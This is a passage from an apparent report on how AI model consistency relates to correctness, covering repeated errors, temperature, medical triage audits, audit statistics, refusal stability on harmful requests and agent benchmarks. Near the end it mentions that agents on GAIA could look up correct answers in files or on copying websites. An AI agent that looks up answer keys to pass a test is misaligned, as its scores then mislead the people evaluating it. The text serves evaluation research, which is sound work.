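Real models make both kinds of error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the fixed kind, which they call self-consistent errors. Let $r^g$ be the model's greedy answer to a question and $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be further answers sampled at a temperature above zero. The error is self-consistent if $r^g$ is wrong and

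$$r_1 \equiv r_2 \equiv \cdots \equiv r_k \equiv r^g$$

where $\equiv$ means that two answers have the same meaning. The researchers drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5. Fifteen matching samples don't prove that an error is completely fixed, because a wrong answer with a 95% share would produce them 46% of the time.

Tan and colleagues tested nine models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed about as common or became slightly more so. The larger models therefore made fewer mistakes, but a greater share of those mistakes would recur however many times the models were rerun. The researchers did not establish the cause, but suggested it may be common misconceptions in the training data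 or biases from later training.

The researchers then tested several error-detection methods on three of these models and one from the Mistral family, all with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two question sets.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
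| Classifier that uses the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same classifier plus a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on errors that never vary. Its AUROC can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary a little, so a perfectly repeated error looks safer than a typical right answer. The results for the other methods are more informative because none of them counts agreement between runs, yet all were worse at finding self-consistent errors than other errors.

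The second model checks the first model's answer. As it processes the answer, a small classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, uses the second model's internal activity to estimate whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of this classifier's score and the score from the first model's classifier. When Llama 3.1-70B checked Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.825 to 0.879. The checker's classifier alone reached 0.874, so nearly all of the gain came from the second model, which needs only the text of the answer. A hospital could in principle use an open model to check a closed one this way if it had enough marked answers to train the classifier.

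A checker is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on just 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer.

Newer models may share more of their errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from professional finance exams and others that required calculations from financial tables. Both models were wrong on 282 of the 4,264 shared items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors had been independent. On 159 of the 282, both were consistently wrong. Some of this overlap must arise because some questions are harder, but the cause hardly matters to a hospital choosing one model to check another.

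Zhang and colleagues also measured how many errors a consistency filter would let through. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, shuffling the options or translating it, and made three variants of each kind. For each set of variants, they scored from 0 to 1 how well the answers agreed with the original answer. About 90% of the scores were at least 0.8. The original answer was wrong in 5.8% of these cases, compared with 34% of the rest.

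Inconsistency was a strong sign of error, but the consistent group was so much larger that it still contained 60% of the wrong answers. Discarding the inconsistent results would have cut the error rate only from 8.7% to 5.8%. In 78% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

These tests mostly changed the question, so they were stricter than plain repetition. An answer that stays the same when the question is translated into German would presumably also stay the same in an identical rerun, so reruns would probably miss more than 60% of errors.

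### How reasoning changes the errors

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested how written reasoning affects the spread of a model's wrong answers. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so that differences in size and training wouldn't be confused with the effect of reasoning. Four other models brought the total to eight configurations. Each configuration answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 answers.

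The *collision index* measures how often wrong answers coincide. If $n$ of the answers to a problem are wrong, and $n_a$ of those give the particular wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The index is the chance that two wrong answers, drawn at random from the runs on a case, are the same. Suppose six of eight runs give a wrong diagnosis, pneumonia in four runs and a blood clot in the lung in two. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5) = 0.47. It would be 1 if all six wrong diagnoses were pneumonia and 0 if all six were different. When a case has only two possible decisions, all wrong answers are the same and the index is always 1, so it is informative only for cases with three or more possible decisions.

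Althoubi made ten comparisons, using both Qwen3 models on five sets of problems. In all ten, wrong answers coincided more often when reasoning was on, and the median increase in the index was 0.13. The table shows the results for the larger model. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are sets of maths problems with open answers, while GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice, with four and ten options respectively.

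| Problems | Collision index, reasoning on | Collision index, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 3% | 12% |
| AIME | 0.19 | 0.10 | 14% | 79% |
| AMC | 0.59 | 0.16 | 5% | 31% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.74 | 0.61 | 27% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.77 | 0.59 | 11% | 19% |

The share of problems that were "mostly wrong", meaning that fewer than half of the runs were right, fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 37% with reasoning off to 14% with it on. But the wrong answers that remained were more alike.

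The index could be higher with reasoning on because the model then gets the easier problems right, which leaves the harder ones. Althoubi checked this by keeping only problems on which the model gave at least two wrong answers in each mode. The index was still higher with reasoning on in nine of the ten comparisons, and the tenth had too few such problems. Many of the individual differences are imprecise, so the main evidence is that all nine are in the same direction.

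On MATH-500, an eight-run vote removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the models reasoned. On the other four sets combined, it removed 16% of the errors with reasoning and 9% without. More similar errors should make voting less useful, but an opposing effect roughly cancelled this out.

With reasoning on, agreement between runs became a slightly weaker indicator of errors. On those four sets, its AUROC for the smaller Qwen3 model was 0.81, compared with 0.87 with reasoning off, and the larger model showed a similar drop. A hospital would still be better off with reasoning on, because the drop is small compared with the reduction in errors, but the remaining errors would be harder to find by rerunning.

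### Lower temperatures can hide errors

Temperature can make errors more or less visible without changing how many there are. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers matched. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-instruct on general-knowledge questions.

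| Temperature | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Inconsistent, right answer most common | Inconsistent, wrong answer most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 7% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 12% | 15% | 24% |
| 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 21% | 29% |

The most common answer was wrong on about 36% of questions at every temperature. At temperature 1.0, rerunning the model would have revealed variation on most of these questions. At 0.3, the model repeated the same wrong answer on almost every run for 22% of all questions, three times as many as at 1.0. A consistent answer was right 73% of the time at 0.3 and 86% of the time at 1.0.

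Raising the temperature revealed much less about a larger model. Llama-3.3-70B was consistently wrong on 18% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3 and 16% at 1.0, and hardly any of its errors varied from run to run.

The pattern was also weaker on medical exam questions. For the medical model Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, consistent answers were right 74% of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 79% at 1.0. For BioMistral-7B, the share fell from 34% to 20%. A higher temperature therefore doesn't reliably make consistent answers more likely to be right, especially when a model is weak in the subject.

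D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, found a similar split between two medical models on 91 questions about hormone disorders in children. At temperature 0.3, HuatuoGPT-o1 gave the same answer in all ten runs on 25 questions and was right on 14 of them. At 1.0, it was unanimous on 14 questions and right on 10. Diabetica-7B was unanimous on 29 questions at 0.3 and right on 13, and at 1.0 it was unanimous on 10 and right on 3. The counts are small and come from weak models, none of which answered more than about 35% of the questions correctly with sampling turned off, but they show that unanimous answers can be wrong more often than right.

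A specialist reviewed 12 of HuatuoGPT-o1's wrong answers. They were chosen because the model had preferred its own explanation to the official one regardless of the order in which the two were presented. Only two contained false statements. More often, the model had overlooked an important laboratory result, and the specialist considered some of the reasoning acceptable. A reader who checks only whether each sentence is true could easily miss such omissions.

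D'Amario and colleagues also ran the four best models without sampling on two computers with different graphics cards and software versions. The answers matched on only 45% to 75% of the questions, so an answer that is fixed on one machine can evidently differ on another. Accuracy, however, changed by less than five percentage points.

### Missed emergencies that became more consistent

*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) is the clearest medical example. Harada gave GPT-4o mini invented patients with symptoms described in Japanese, and had it choose one of ten actions, from resting at home to calling an ambulance. The 24 urgent cases paired different patients with six scenarios, including a sudden severe headache, a swollen face with throat discomfort, and bleeding that was difficult to stop.

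Harada tried two prompts at temperatures of 1.0 and 0, and wrote that the lower temperature made the model "more stably wrong". On the urgent cases, lowering the temperature raised the average modal share from 0.44 to 0.91 with one prompt and from 0.46 to 0.93 with the other. At temperature 1.0, 100% of answers with one prompt and 99.7% with the other recommended action that was not urgent enough. At temperature 0, all answers did. For all three symptoms above, the most common recommendation at temperature 0 was self-care.

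The variation between runs at temperature 1.0 would have shown that the model had no settled recommendation, but detecting it would have saved few patients because the answers mostly varied between inadequate actions. Even a rule that escalated a case if any run called for emergency care would almost never have applied.

Whether consistency helped depended on whether the most common answer was a good one. On the mild cases, the same change was harmless and probably useful. The modal share rose from 0.53 to 0.85 with one prompt and from 0.60 to 0.86 with the other. No answer at either temperature fell outside the broad range Harada considered acceptable, and a few overcautious recommendations disappeared.

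The audit doesn't show that GPT-4o mini would miss nearly every emergency in practice. Both prompts told the model to behave like a layperson, so it may have been predicting what an ordinary patient would do instead of giving its best advice. It often marked the case as needing immediate action while choosing self-care. Harada also based the acceptable actions on published guidance and didn't have doctors judge each case. The comparison between temperatures is more reliable because these problems affected both.

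### Whether variation is still a useful warning

A hospital would lose nothing by suppressing variation if inconsistent answers were no more likely to be wrong than consistent ones. Shyr and colleagues found little connection between consistency and accuracy when they tested ChatGPT-4 on 518 medical exam questions. With four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect diagnoses. With the fifth, which was based on recognizing patterns of symptoms, token probabilities were more stable when the diagnosis was correct.

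This result is weaker evidence about decisions than it first appears. The repeatability scores measured how similar whole responses were in meaning and how concentrated the token probabilities were. Two long responses that discuss the same symptoms and tests can score as very similar even if they end with different diagnoses. The labels for right and wrong were also based on answers from an earlier study, not on the 100 new runs of each case.

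Studies that compare the answers themselves usually find, as Zhang and colleagues did, that answers that vary between runs are more likely to be wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined confident errors by an Apple model that runs on users' devices. Users couldn't detect these errors, and a classifier that used only what users could see did no better than chance. Agreement over five runs was the only signal that worked well on both trivia and maths. Its AUROC exceeded that of the best single-run signal by 0.19 on trivia and 0.11 on maths.

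Variation in an agent's actions can also be a warning of error. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, agents that took at most two different sequences of actions across runs of a task were right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% for those that took four or more. On the hardest tasks, however, 52 of 61 consistent results were wrong. This is partly because the study defined hard tasks as those with an average accuracy below 40%. It also attributes about 30% of those 52 wrong results to something other than a genuine repeated error.

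Consistency may be more misleading when a buyer uses it to choose between models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models with higher self-consistency were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes, but that within any one model, self-consistency did not predict which medical concepts would lead to mistakes. The study measured whether models agreed with their own answers when evaluating them, so the results may not carry over to repeated runs. Another reason for caution is that Llama 3.2-1B, the smallest of the three models Shyr and colleagues tested, changed the meaning of its output least between prompts.

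### The case for consistency by itself

Errors that repeat are easier to investigate. If a patient complains about a rating, an engineer can rerun the file on the fixed-error model and see the mistake at once. With the random-error model, which is wrong on 20% of runs, five reruns will all be correct 33% of the time, and the engineer may conclude that nothing is wrong. Confirming a repair takes even longer. The engineer needs 14 correct runs in a row before the chance of getting that result from an unrepaired model falls below 5%. If the original error rate was 1%, the engineer needs 299.

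Software can also catch some repeated errors. In one of Riasat's gene-ranking tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 returned 20 gene names per run that did not appear in its input table, and invented names recurred from run to run. A program that compared the names with the table would have caught every one.

Other repeated errors in the same study are much harder to notice. When Riasat asked for all the genes within a certain range of statistical significance, Gemini 3's answer included the 35 correct genes and about 90 others. All of the names could have been real entries in the table, so checking them would not have exposed the mistake. Finding it required a separate statistical analysis. Reproducibility helps an engineer study an error only after somebody has found it.

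The same limit applies to people who want to contest a decision. A benefits claimant can challenge a rule more easily if the system applies it every time, but first needs to know what the rule is, and the model's explanation may not be a reliable guide. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested six models on clinical decisions and found that explanations tended to be less faithful when answers were more consistent (correlation −0.47). The paper suggests that a model which keeps giving the same answer may rely on a stable shortcut. If the explanation describes something else, the claimant will contest the wrong reason on appeal.

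Equal treatment is the best reason to value consistency even when the answer is wrong. If two patients with identical files are both sent home by mistake, neither can complain that the hospital favored the other. But if a less consistent model would have admitted one of them, the consistent model left that patient worse off and helped nobody. A model can also treat identical files consistently and still be biased, as in the eating-disorder study.

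### The case against it

A high consistency score can reassure people about a system that is getting worse or was never safe. Someone who saw only Harada's modal shares would think that the lower temperature had doubled the model's reliability on emergencies, when its repeated answers in those cases were never right. Readers can avoid this mistake by separately checking how often the repeated answers were right.

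Fixed errors also affect the same people each time. A patient whom the fixed-error model rates wrongly will get the same wrong rating on a second visit, while the random-error model has an 80% chance of correcting its error. This matters most to people with unusual symptoms or circumstances, if those are the cases the model consistently gets wrong.

The loss of a warning sign is a weaker objection, because an organisation can keep the warning and still give consistent decisions. A hospital could issue its official rating at temperature 0, then run the same file several more times at temperature 1 and use those runs only to decide whether a doctor should review it. Two patients with identical files would get the same rating, though the extra runs might lead to a review for one and not the other. This costs more and isn't possible with models whose temperature is fixed. It also misses errors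 that every run repeats, so doctors would still need to check some of the cases on which all the runs agreed.

Consistency helps most when the model's usual answer is right, because removing the remaining variation makes decisions both fairer and more accurate, as in the random-error model. When the usual answer is wrong, the hospital should correct it before making the model more consistent. Until then, patients are safer if the model doesn't make the final decision.

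## How many cases and runs an audit needs

A hospital testing a triage model before using it should choose how many patient files to include, and how many times to run the model on each, based on what it wants to find out. Measuring average accuracy takes many files, each run once. Finding the files whose ratings vary between runs takes dozens of runs per file. Showing that dangerous answers are rare takes hundreds or thousands of runs, preferably on different files.

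### Average accuracy

Luck can affect a measured accuracy in two ways. The files in the test may be easier or harder than the hospital's usual ones, and the model may do unusually well or badly on the runs that the hospital happens to see. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with the law of total variance. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a run of case $i$ is right, and $\bar{p}$ its average over all cases. Then

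$$\underbrace{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between cases, } V_b} + \underbrace{\mathrm{mean}\bigl[p_i(1-p_i)\bigr]}_{\text{within cases, } V_w}$$

The between-case variance is large when the model finds some cases much harder than others. The within-case variance comes from the runs, and it is half the chance that two runs of a case differ in whether they are right. With $N$ cases and $K$ runs of each, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

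$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_b + V_w/K}{N}}$$

Suppose a hospital can afford 1,000 calls to a model that is right 80% of the time. The total variance in correctness is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Assume that 0.10 of this is variance between cases and 0.06 is variance between runs of the same case.

| Cases | Runs per case | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.013 | ±2.5 points |
| 500 | 2 | 0.016 | ±3.2 points |
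| 200 | 5 | 0.024 | ±4.6 points |
| 50 | 20 | 0.045 | ±8.9 points |

Running each case more times reduces only the error from variation between runs, while adding cases also reduces the error from differences between cases. If cases differ in difficulty and new ones cost nothing, one run per case therefore always gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of calls.

New cases usually do cost money, because someone has to establish the right answer. If that costs $L$ per case and a run costs $r$, the best number of runs per case is $\sqrt{(V_w/V_b)(L/r)}$. When a specialist's review costs 20 times as much as a run, this gives 3.5 runs in the example. But three or four runs per case lower the standard error by only about a tenth compared with spending the same money on more cases with one run each.

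If the hospital has only 200 files with known answers, five runs of each lower the standard error from 0.028 to 0.024. No number of runs could bring it below 0.022.

An auditor can easily underestimate the margin. Suppose the hospital runs the same 200 files five times and calculates the margin from the spread of the five overall scores. It will get a standard error of about 0.008, a third of the true figure, because all five scores come from the same files. Wang finds this mistake in the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents with fewer than 100 tasks. The smaller figure is right only if those exact cases are all that matters, as in a driving test with a published list of questions.

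Auditors should also keep the result of every run on every case, not just the overall scores, because the individual results give a more precise estimate of run-to-run variance. In Wang's example of 100 questions run five times, the estimate from the five overall scores was about 500 times as variable as the one from the individual results.

### Comparing two systems

Repeated runs are worth more when a hospital compares two models on the same files, such as the current version and its proposed replacement. A file that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out when the hospital subtracts one score from the other. The run-to-run variance does not cancel, because each model's runs are separate draws:

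$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{V_d + (V_{w,A} + V_{w,B})/K}{N}}$$

Here $V_d$ is the variance between cases in the difference between the two models' chances of being right. Suppose $V_d$ is 0.02 and each model's within-case variance is 0.06. On 200 files, using five runs per model instead of one lowers the standard error of the difference from 0.026 to 0.015. Running each model once on 1,000 files would lower it slightly further, to 0.012, so reruns are mainly useful when the hospital can't get more files.

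Real comparisons often look like this example. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the within-case part of the difference was typically larger than the between-case part. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an analyst who runs two models once each and ignores the pairing can detect only a gap of 11 percentage points or more if both models solve about half of the problems. Pairing the results or averaging over many runs lowers the smallest detectable gap to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

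Wang also compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, using 500 software tasks. With one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five successive training checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

Wang's rule of thumb for planning is that, with one run per case, the standard error of a paired difference is roughly $\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/N}$, the same as for one model alone. A hospital comparing two models that are each right about 80% of the time on 1,000 cases should not expect to detect a difference smaller than about 2.5 points.

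Lowering the temperature makes reruns less useful without reducing the number of cases an audit needs. On a test of code reasoning, most of the variance in the paired differences was within cases at a temperature of 0.8 and between cases at 0.2, but the total variance was about the same.

Wang's evidence comes from tests with a known right answer, and the method does not account for clusters of similar cases. Fifty files from one ward may be so alike that they provide far less information than fifty independent files. The averages also describe single runs rather than votes. If one model is right in 60% of runs on every question and another in 90%, a vote over enough runs will make both right almost every time. A hospital that plans to use five-run votes should therefore test five-run votes and count each vote as one run.

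### Finding the unstable cases

An audit with one run per case can't identify a single unstable case. For the file that splits 95/5, the first section put the chance of seeing both answers at 23% in 5 runs and 64% in 20. Raising it to 95% takes 59 runs. If the less common answer has a share $q$, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it is approximately

$$K = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

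| Share of the less common answer | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Screening 1,000 files for answers that appear in only 5% of runs could take 59,000 calls, or 59 per file. A hospital can stop running a file as soon as two answers differ, but this saves no calls on stable files, which are usually the majority.

If the hospital only wants to know how often decisions change overall, two runs of each file are enough. With 1,000 files and a true pairwise disagreement of 10%, the margin of error is about ±2 percentage points. It could keep the 59-run test for files where a rare answer would do the most harm, such as those with symptoms of a heart attack. At temperature 0, it should spread the runs over busy and quiet hours, since server load may be the only thing that varies.

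### Refusals of harmful requests

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how well a single run represents a model's behavior on harmful requests. The study used 876 requests from two standard safety benchmarks and four small open models. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

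The table shows the share of requests on which the label changed at least once.

| Model | All 20 runs | 5 runs at temperature 0 | 5 runs at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The first column mixes temperatures, so some of its changes come from temperature differences and not from repetition. Many changes were between a refusal and partial help. Counting partial help as a refusal lowers the average over the four models from 24.9% to 11.4%, while counting it as compliance lowers it to 17.8%.

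Responses to most requests were stable. The average modal share over the 20 runs was between 0.94 and 0.97, and only 7% to 12% of requests fell below 0.8. In an exploratory analysis that sorted requests by keyword, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyrighted text fell below 0.8, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that responses vary more when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. If so, a model will look less stable on a benchmark with many copyright requests than on a benchmark with few.

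Larsen measured how often a small number of Llama 3.1 8B runs gave the same label as the majority of all five runs at the same temperature.

| Temperature | 1 run | 3 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

With all 20 runs pooled across temperatures, one run matched the majority 92.5% of the time, three runs 95.1% and ten runs 97.8%. Larsen recommends one run per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

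These figures are somewhat too favorable. The chance that one of the five runs matches their majority is the modal share, which tends to be too high when estimated from so few runs. A request that truly splits 50/50 between two labels has an average modal share of 0.69 over five runs. The majority label from five runs may also differ from the majority label over hundreds.

Whether one run per request is enough depends on the purpose of the test, although Larsen concludes that single-run testing is insufficient for assessing safety. Running each of 876 requests once gives an average refusal rate with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points when the rate is near 80%. That is precise enough for many uses, and the mislabelled requests partly cancel out in the average. One run is much less adequate for labelling an individual request.

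The majority label is the wrong measure for rare harm. If a model refuses a request in 19 of 20 runs, its majority label is "refusal" and a single run matches it 95% of the time. An auditor who followed Larsen's recommendation would probably record the request as safe, although one run in 20 produces a harmful response. The four models are also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so leading models may have quite different rates.

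### Noise from automated graders

Some of the changes in Larsen's study came from the grader rather than the models. The main grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so it could label the same text differently on different runs. Larsen checked this on requests where a model's five responses at temperature 0 were character-for-character identical. The grader gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama, but on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 changes at that temperature were therefore false. The true number could be higher, because Qwen's responses to most requests were not identical and so could not be checked this way.

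Other graders may be noisier. GPT-5.6 Luna, as an earlier section described, changed its verdict on 11 of 82 items when it graded them twice. An auditor can measure the problem by sending the same outputs to the grader more than once. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the grader contradicts itself on a share $g$ of identical pairs. If its mistakes are independent and equally likely on every output, a true pairwise disagreement of $D$ will appear as

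$$D_{\text{observed}} = D + g - 2Dg$$

If the audit shows 10% disagreement and the grader contradicts itself 3.6% of the time ($g$ = 3.6%), the true rate is about 6.9%, so nearly a third of the apparent inconsistency comes from the grader. The auditor should measure $g$ on the outputs of the model under test, because $g$ can vary a lot between models. In Larsen's study, it was 0.4% for Llama and 3.6% for Qwen 2.5 across all temperatures.

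Repeated grading won't remove a grader's bias. Llama 3.1 70B also graded the responses of two of the models, and it agreed with Claude, the first grader, on 89% of them. But Llama labelled 87% of these responses as refusals, while Claude labelled 80%. That seven-point difference is several times the standard error from sampling the requests, and more runs would not reduce it. Larsen had no human labels, so the study can't show which grader was more accurate. A hospital should have doctors label a sample of the outputs, including some that the grader labelled safe.

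### Dangerous answers that never appeared

Suppose a hospital runs 300 files and the model gives no dangerous answers. The true rate may still be above zero. If each run has a probability $r$ of being dangerous, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

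Statisticians call this the rule of three, because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. With 300 clean runs, the upper 95% bound on the rate of dangerous answers is about 1%. If one of the 300 runs gives a dangerous answer, the bound rises to 1.6%, and with two it rises to 2.1%. To lower the bound to one in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 clean runs.

The rule applies only to independent runs, so running one file 300 times gives a bound for that file alone. Suppose the model always gives a dangerous answer on 1% of files and never on the rest. Running 300 different files once each will reveal the problem 95% of the time. Running 30 files ten times each takes the same number of calls but will reveal it only 26% of the time. If instead every file has a 1% chance of a dangerous answer on each run, both designs detect the problem equally often. Using different files is the safer choice when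 nobody knows which pattern applies.

The sample must also contain enough cases in which the dangerous mistake is possible. If 2% of patients are emergencies, 300 ordinary files will include about six. If the system rates all six correctly, the upper bound on its rate of missed emergencies is still 39%. To lower that bound to 1%, the hospital needs 300 emergency files, and the system must rate all of them correctly.

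Undetected mistakes weaken the bound further. If the grader catches only 80% of dangerous answers, 300 runs with no flagged answers support a bound of 1.25%. Wrongly flagging 1% of safe answers is less of a problem, because a doctor can read the three or so false alarms.

Testing can't establish the very low rates that some industries require. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target in US aviation of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error. A hospital that needs a rate far below one in 1,000 will also need other safeguards, such as requiring a doctor's approval before anyone is sent home based on the model's rating.

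### Agents that must succeed every time

An agent that renews a prescription correctly 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of getting eight renewals right in a row, because $0.9^8 = 0.43$. This chance of succeeding $k$ times running is called pass^k. Rabanser and colleagues credit the measure to the makers of τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. If $p_t$ is the chance of success on task $t$, then

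$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \mathrm{mean}\bigl[p_t^k\bigr], \qquad \text{pass@}k = \mathrm{mean}\bigl[1-(1-p_t)^k\bigr]$$

The similarly named pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts. It is useful when a programmer can test ten versions of a program and keep one that works, but not when a patient receives the agent's first attempt.

An evaluator can't calculate pass^k from average accuracy. An agent with 90% average accuracy has a pass^8 of 43% if it succeeds 90% of the time on every task, but 90% if it always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. To estimate pass^k directly, the evaluator needs at least $k$ runs of each task. With $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of possible sets of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded.

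Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 to mid-2026 on GAIA's 165 tasks, which involve web research, files and several steps of reasoning. They also tested the models on 26 τ-bench tasks for an airline's customer service agent. They set the temperature to 0 where the provider allowed it, so the agents may look more consistent than they would be at higher settings.

Their outcome consistency score (formula in the first section) is an average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if its runs split evenly. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, an earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with any disagreement between runs. Scores from the first version of the paper are therefore not comparable with the current ones.

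Princeton also publishes results for individual models. The table combines figures from the *Provider* page for Google, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last column is calculated from the scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 6 |
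| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 |

The calculation assumes three runs per task. The paper describes five, but the figures fit three exactly. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three per task), but no number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) would round to that percentage.

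GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-5.2 on consistency because of a single task. With only 26 tasks, the standard error of each score is around 0.07, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The 19-point accuracy gap between the two models is much better evidence of progress.

Claude 3 Haiku's consistency is close to GPT-5.5's mostly because it fails consistently. GPT-5.5 must have succeeded in all three runs on 18 or 19 of the tasks, and Claude 3 Haiku on no more than three. A buyer would learn more from pass^3 than from the consistency score, because pass^3 counts only tasks on which a model succeeds in all three runs.

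Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. The evidence on outcome consistency is more mixed. Averaged over both sets of tasks, the tracker's outcome consistency scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, and the four most accurate agents have the four highest. But the least accurate agent, which succeeds 16.7% of the time, scores 0.80, higher than ten of the others. Results also depend heavily on the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, where overall consistency is an average across outcomes, actions and use of time and computing. An agent that books a hospital's appointments consistently may therefore not be equally consistent at researching a patient's history.

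Errors in the test can change scores by more than any of these differences. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the rest, such as wrong answer keys. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the full set and 71.8% on the corrected one, though the remaining tasks may also be easier. The team also discovered that agents working on GAIA could find the correct answers in a file or on websites that had copied them, and blocked access to them. An agent that looks up the answer on every run would appear accurate and consistent, so rerunning it would not expose the problem.

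The project reports safety separately from overall reliability because an average can hide a rare disaster. Its safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs that broke a rule and the average severity of those violations. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on the airline tasks even though it broke a rule in five of 78 runs. Even if all 78 runs were independent, the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. GPT-4o judged the violations, so an airline would also need people to check some of the runs that GPT-4o passed.

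## Records, replay and which answer counts

A hospital sends a patient with chest pain home because the model rated the file non-urgent, and a year later the family asks how that happened. One view is that the hospital should have used a deterministic system, so that anyone could rerun the file and get the same output. Another is that, because the output was a random draw, the hospital should rerun the file many times and tell the family how often the model would have rated it urgent.

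### Exact replay

A replay can show whether a record is genuine. If it reproduces the stored output word for word, the family can be confident that the hospital used the model, input and settings it claims. If the outputs differ, something in the record is wrong. Replay also lets an engineer repeat the mistake at will and trace it through the reasoning.

Thinking Machines Lab notes that results can change with the GPU or the software version, so replaying a decision requires preserving both along with the model, even with the slower software. A provider that runs ordinary software would also have to recreate the batch that contained the request. A hospital that buys a commercial service can't do any of this itself.

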